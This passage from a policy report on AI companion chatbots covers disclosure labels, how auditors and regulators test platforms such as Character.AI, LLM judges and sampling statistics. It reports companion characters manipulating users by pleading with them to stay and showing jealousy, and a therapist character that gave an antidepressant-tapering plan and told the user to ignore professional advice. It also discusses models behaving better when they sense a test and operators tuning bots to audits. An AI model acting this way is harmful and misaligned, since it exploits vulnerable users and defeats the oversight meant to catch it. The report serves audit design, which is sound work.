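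Notice requirements are also easy to enforce. A missing notice is a small violation, but an investigator can detect it by opening the app and starting a chat. Proving manipulation, as the EU's ban on manipulative techniques requires, is much harder.

These arguments support different designs for adults and children. For most adults, Connecticut's first option, a constant label outside the chat, is better than New York's repeated notices because it informs those who are confused about what they are talking to without interrupting those who are lonely. However, people stop noticing a label that never changes. Interruptions are easier to justify for children, who are more likely to need both a reminder that the chatbot isn't human and a break from the chat.

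Elapsed time is an odd trigger for a reminder. A notice that a bot isn't human is most useful when the user is about to act on the belief that it is. If Wren says she'll be lonely all night, the user needs the notice then, not at the three-hour mark. A platform that can detect that moment could show the notice, but it could just as well stop Wren from pleading.

### Would it help to disclose the traits?

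A label such as "acts jealous when you mention friends" would tell users something most of them can't otherwise find out. Nobody seems to have tested whether the label would also weaken the jealousy's effect on them.

Telling users that a character begs everyone to stay may reduce their guilt about leaving, because the plea works partly by sounding like a spontaneous reaction to their departure. Disclosure may be less effective against appeals to curiosity, since a user can know that "one more thing" is a hook and still want to hear what it is.

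A label could also backfire. Many users look for possessive characters, so the warning would attract them. Operators might also treat the behaviour as acceptable because the user was warned. That defence would be weak whenever the character's jealousy extended to the user's real life.

De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment could be adapted to test this. Half of the participants would see a trait label before chatting with Jessie, and the researchers would compare how long each half stayed after the chatbot's pleas. With six replies, each tested with and without a label, the original sample of 1,161 would split into twelve groups of about 97. Groups that small would be enough to detect only a large difference, so the new version would need either fewer replies or several thousand people.

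Disclosing who wrote a character would probably do less to protect users. Users learn very little from a username, and a real name could expose a 15-year-old creator to strangers. It would be more useful to disclose whether another user or the company wrote the character. Users who knew that xAI wrote Ani to be jealous, for example, would know that the company was responsible.

As with trait labels, evidence is lacking on whether notices about profit protect users. "We earn more if you chat for longer" might make users suspicious when a companion pleads with them to stay, or they might ignore it like most small print. A notice at the point of payment might be more useful. For example, the app could display "Continuing this argument requires a subscription" when a user runs out of free messages for the day while the companion is angry.

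## How could a platform with millions of characters be audited?

An auditor would find most of the tactics common on a platform by testing a few hundred characters chosen at random and a few hundred chosen by how much people use them. Getting access to the right information, judging the conversations reliably and keeping the operator from preparing for the test are harder than choosing the sample. Campaign groups have so far tested characters without access to the companies' hidden instructions. Regulators have questioned companies but haven't tested their characters.

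### Why testing the base model isn't enough

Testing only the base model would take less work, but a platform may have more than one. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026), a third of the models Character.AI used in September 2025 were its own. About half were commercial models that someone had trained further, and 15% came from hobbyist communities. Some of the models are for tasks other than chat, such as turning text into speech.

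Results also depend on the character and the user. Wei and colleagues found that characters on the same platform differed by more than chance would explain. In the crisis test by Liao and colleagues, high-intensity harm occurred in 30% to 100% of companion conversations, depending on the product, the simulated user and the stage of the crisis. An auditor who tested only one combination of these could have reported either figure.

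Some failures appear only late in a conversation. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) describes a test user who told a Character.AI therapist character that they might stop taking an antidepressant. At the 48th message, the character urged caution and asked whether the user had spoken to their doctor. Around the 97th, it gave them a plan for reducing the dose. When the user later mentioned that their psychiatrist thought the drug was good for them, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." A test that stopped at the 50th message would have missed the last two responses.

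*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* notes that companion apps often behave differently on new accounts, so the researchers exchanged 40 rounds of small talk with Replika before testing it.

The product also changes. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi told eSafety that they used people's conversations to train their models further, so even an accurate audit applies only to the version the auditor tested.

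### The audits so far

Campaign groups have concentrated on Character.AI. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adults posing as children talked to 50 of the platform's characters. Hengesbach and Winters, of the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested five of the platform's most used therapist and psychiatrist characters. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) announced ratings of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and others, based on tests the charity ran with Stanford mental health experts.

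Regulators have used their legal powers to demand information. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) ordered seven companies to explain how they run companion chatbots. In Australia, eSafety sent notices to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, another character platform.

| Auditor | Method | Access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParentsTogether Action | About 50 hours of chat as five invented children | Ordinary child accounts | 669 harmful replies, 173 of them classed as emotional manipulation or addiction |
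| Hengesbach and Winters | One chat of roughly 100–200 messages with each of five characters | Ordinary free account | Two characters gave plans for coming off an antidepressant |
| Common Sense Media | Expert testing against a list of harms | Teenage and adult test accounts | Character.AI rated "unacceptable" for under-18s |
| FTC | Written questions to seven companies | Legal power to demand answers | No results found by early December 2026 |
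| eSafety | Written questions to four companies | Legal power to demand answers | No robust age checks at any of the four |

The ParentsTogether figure of 669 can't be converted to a rate because the researchers did not report how many harmless replies they received. They probably raised the count by talking to 50 characters for 15 minutes each, then continuing with the 26 that offered ideas of their own and asked questions. In some conversations, they brought up sensitive topics to see how the characters would respond. The 173 replies they categorized as manipulation include claims to be human as well as claims to feel abandoned, so not all of them were attempts to keep a child online.

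Still, an audit like this can show that a behaviour exists, and anyone can check the result because the group published its transcripts. Long conversations also revealed behaviour that a list of questions would miss. For example, when the researchers took breaks, many characters sent messages asking them to come back.

After Hengesbach and Winters stopped chatting, Character.AI similarly sent them emails with the subject line "Therapy bot sent you a message". The inbox preview showed part of the character's message, but the email contained only a button that led back to the chat. This pressure comes from the platform's design, so testing the model alone could not have revealed it.

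Some of Common Sense Media's testers also found that the restrictions on teenage accounts seemed to disappear when they switched from text to voice. This is a good reason for auditors to test voice. But the group's rating gives no failure rate and dates from April 2025, months before Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, so it is weak evidence about the platform now.

IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes a larger exercise by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, with more than 700 responses from ten chatbots. The exercise tested whether the chatbots would help teenagers plan violence, so it didn't measure emotional pressure.

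### What regulators learned by asking

The FTC asked companies how they develop and approve characters, make money from engagement, and test for harm before and after release. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had called for the study after reports that employees might have warned their companies they were doing too little to protect young users. Outsiders can't learn about these practices or any such warnings by chatting with a bot.

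But the FTC's inquiry is a study, not an enforcement case, and it focuses on children. The FTC also left out PolyBuzz and Talkie, the two apps with the most manipulative replies in the audit of farewells.

The Australian notices produced published answers. Character.AI reported 37 people working on trust and safety, 16 of them moderators. Chai reported the equivalent of 6.5, while Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated staff. Chub AI withdrew from Australia during the process. According to eSafety, Chai later ended free access there, and Nomi promised further age checks.

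eSafety did not test whether the companies' answers were true, and some are hard to reconcile. It found that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, yet Chai said that a special model gave such users "resources and de-escalation". Chai may have been describing a later improvement, but an auditor with a test account could have checked.

The questions also centred on child abuse material, self-harm and pornography. A companion that begs adults to stay could pass on all three.

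eSafety asked how often the companies' detection tools were wrong. Nomi and Chub AI had no current figures, and Chai answered only "high", "medium" or "low". Character.AI said its methods didn't produce an error rate, but also that it measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of a tool's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful cases that it catches. Together they describe both kinds of error, so a regulator could ask for those figures next time.

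### Can software judge the conversations?

An audit of thousands of conversations needs software to read them, usually a language model acting as a judge. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models as judges on 2,123 Replika conversations. Each model had to put every conversation into one of nine categories: sexual behaviour, antisocial behaviour, physical aggression, verbal aggression, substance abuse, self-harm and suicide, control, manipulation, or no harm.

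| Measure | Result across the 20 models |
|---|---|
| Conversations put in the right category | 26% to 86% |
| Best precision for substance abuse | 99% |
| Best precision for control | 91% |
| Best precision for manipulation | 75% |
| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | 3% to 90% |

Manipulation was the only category in which every model's precision was below 80%. A quarter of the conversations the best model labelled as manipulation belonged in another category. CompanionGuard, the guardrail described earlier, had the same weakness.

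Precision doesn't measure how much manipulation the models missed. One Mistral model had perfect precision for "no harm", but only because it rarely used that label. It passed 48 of the 465 harmless conversations and flagged the other 417.

Sixteen of the 20 models had precision below 80% for "no harm", meaning that more than a fifth of the conversations each of them labelled harmless were harmful. Ren and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution, but it shows too little caution. The separate figures for false alarms do show excessive caution.

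The benchmark may also make the judge models look better than they are. One person labelled the conversations and agreed only moderately with the models' most common answers (a kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That person then revised the labels using the models' answers as a reference, so the researchers scored the models against labels the models had influenced.

The selection of conversations is another problem. Ren and colleagues collected 43,851 snippets from screenshots on Replika's Reddit forum and used six models to filter them. No person reviewed the 35,185 snippets that fewer than two of the first three models flagged. Manipulation too subtle for the filter would be missing from the benchmark, and that is the kind an auditor most needs to find.

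Reddit screenshots are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to post a conversation that is shocking, funny or touching than an ordinary one. The benchmark's conversations average only seven messages, which is too short to show a companion gradually drawing someone away from friends. About 48% of the conversations fall under sexual behaviour, but this figure doesn't estimate how often Replika harms its users, because the category includes sexual chats that the user enjoyed and the filtering favoured content that models flagged as unsafe.

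An unreliable judge can still be useful if the auditor knows its error rates. The true share of harmful conversations can be estimated as:

(share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of a platform's conversations. It catches 75% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 9% of harmless ones, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarm rate in the benchmark. The estimated share of harmful conversations is then (12 − 9) ÷ (75 − 9), or about 4.5%. If the false alarm rate on this platform is actually 11%, the estimate falls to 1.6%. When harm is rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can change the estimate substantially, so people should label a few hundred conversations from the platform itself, including some the judge did not flag.

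The model that plays the user needs checking too. Juneja and Lomidze tried seven models before choosing one that could stay in the role of a distressed person without refusing to continue. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an automated auditor's results can depend on the background material it has. Two auditors might therefore reach different conclusions about the same character, so each should publish the instructions and material it gave its software.

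### How many characters are enough?

Suppose 1% of a platform's characters threaten to harm themselves when the user leaves. The chance that a randomly chosen character doesn't do this is 0.99, so the chance that none of *n* characters do is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of a platform's characters use a manipulative tactic, a random sample of 100 characters has a 63% chance of including at least one that uses it. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The size of the library hardly matters, because 300 is a tiny fraction of either one million or ten million characters. If an auditor tests 300 randomly chosen characters and finds none using the tactic, it is probably present in no more than about 1% of the library.

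This assumes that the character makes the threat every time. If it does so in only one conversation out of five, the auditor would need about 1,500 characters with one conversation each. With five conversations per character, the auditor would need only about 450 characters but more than 2,200 conversations. Testing more characters is therefore a better way to find a rare tactic than testing the same ones repeatedly.

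Finding a tactic also takes less work than measuring how common it is. If three of 300 sampled characters made the threat, the best estimate would be 1%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

A random sample of characters can also give a poor picture of what users experience. In the collection studied by Lee and Joseph, 1.6% of characters received more than 80% of interactions. A random sample of 300 would contain about five of these heavily used characters, so the auditor would spend nearly all the effort on characters that account for less than a fifth of interactions.

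Suppose 30% of those heavily used characters beg people to stay and no others do. Only 0.48% of all characters would then beg (0.3 × 1.6%), and a random sample of 300 would miss them all almost one time in four. But if interactions were spread evenly among the heavily used characters, the ones that beg would account for 24% of all interactions (0.3 × 80%). An auditor who chose characters in proportion to their interactions would need only 11 for a 95% chance of finding one that begs.

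Sampling characters only by use could also miss some that do serious harm, such as a suicide-themed character with 200 devoted users. An audit should therefore include a random sample, a sample weighted by use, and a targeted search for the most dangerous kinds of character. The auditor should report the three results separately, because the targeted search would find far more harm than a typical user encounters.

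Outside researchers can only approximate the first two samples. Lee and Joseph found characters by snowball sampling, in which each discovery leads to others, and they warn that this may favour popular characters and active creators. They couldn't see private characters. Public interaction counts cover a character's whole lifetime, so they may not reflect what people use this month. The operator has a complete list of characters and current usage figures.

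Nomi has no library to sample because users can't share their companions. An auditor would have to sample combinations of traits and backstories instead, ideally in proportion to how often users choose them.

### What an audit would test

A thorough audit would cover the whole path from writing a character to using it for months.

| Part of the audit | Test | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|
| What people can create | Submit definitions ranging from mildly clingy to coercive | Which ones the platform accepts, and how they behave |
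| What the platform promotes | Open accounts with different ages and interests | Share of recommended characters who press the user |
| Behaviour at goodbye | Say goodnight to every sampled character | Share of replies that press the user to stay |
| Change over long use | Keep the same accounts for several weeks | Differences from the first day's results |

To test character creation, ParentsTogether published its own character on Character.AI, and it became available immediately with no apparent review. If an auditor published a coercive character, strangers would be exposed to it, but a private character might skip the checks that apply to public ones. The operator could solve this by putting test characters through the public checks without listing them.

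For the promotion test, the auditor would compare the characters on the home page and in search results with a random sample from the library. If 9% of characters in the library are possessive but 30% of recommended characters are, the recommendation system is spreading the trait. The auditor could also use this test to check companies' claims, such as Chai's statement to eSafety that it removed characters from its public feed and default search when its software judged them inappropriate for children.

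The goodbye test should continue for two days after the user leaves. The auditor would record every notification and email in that time, since a character could say a polite goodnight and the app could send a plea an hour later. The test should also include goodbyes in voice mode and goodbyes when a free allowance is about to run out.

An audit of long use should separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of the user's persistence. In the antidepressant example, the test user kept returning to the subject, so either could have made the character less cautious. An auditor could test this by raising the subject once after 100 messages of small talk in some conversations, and repeatedly over 100 messages in others. If the character gave dangerous advice only in the second set, persistence would be the more likely cause.

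Repeating a fixed set of tests every month would help detect unannounced changes. With 200 goodbyes a month, a rise in manipulative replies from 25% to 35% would be about 2.2 standard errors, just large enough to be unlikely by chance. Detecting a smaller rise would take more goodbyes or several months of results.

### Privacy, access and tuning to the test

Real conversations are the best evidence of what happens to users, but they are extremely private. All five characters that Hengesbach and Winters tested promised confidentiality, although Character.AI's terms let the company use and distribute what people write. Some users may have confided in a character because they believed this promise, and giving their chats to an auditor would break it again.

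A safer method is to run the auditor's software on the operator's computers and release only summary statistics, such as how often characters pleaded with users to stay when they said goodbye. People would still have to read some conversations to check the software, and users could volunteer theirs for this. Volunteers might differ from other users, so the auditor should compare the two groups by age, time spent on the platform and types of character used.

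Test accounts avoid most of the privacy problem, but operators can block them. Most companion apps have no interface for outside software, so Juneja and Lomidze had to automate a web browser. A law could require large platforms to give approved auditors accounts with the same characters and settings that ordinary users get.

Even unlimited chatting with a character wouldn't show why it behaves as it does. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies assistants whose owner is the source of the manipulation, and treats detection as classifying an assistant from its replies alone. An auditor of a bot builder should have more than replies to work with. To find out where a character's plea came from, the auditor needs dated copies of the platform prompt, a list of the models in use and the results of the company's engagement experiments.

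Regulators are best placed to demand these records. eSafety can require one-off answers and also repeated reports, which would help track changes. California's annual reports will cover crisis referrals but not emotional pressure. What regulators demand should also depend on a company's size. Nomi told eSafety it had seven staff in total, so an audit that Meta could easily support might stop Nomi's other work for weeks.

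Giving auditors access creates a risk that operators will tune their products to the test. If an operator knows that the auditor always writes "I think I'll log off now", it can train its bots to answer that sentence politely and leave their responses to other goodbyes unchanged. It could also recognise test accounts from their payment details or unusually regular hours. Even if the operator does none of this, a model may behave better when the conversation looks artificial. The judges in *Audit tools of the trade* therefore score how realistic each test was and whether the model seemed aware of being tested.

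Auditors can make their tests harder for a platform to recognize by changing the wording each time, using accounts with ordinary histories and keeping some tests secret. They could publish the secret tests after retiring them so that others can check the work. They should also compare the test results with totals from real conversations. If characters plead with the auditor to stay after 5% of goodbyes, but do so with real users after 20%, either the test conversations are unrealistic or the platform is treating them differently.
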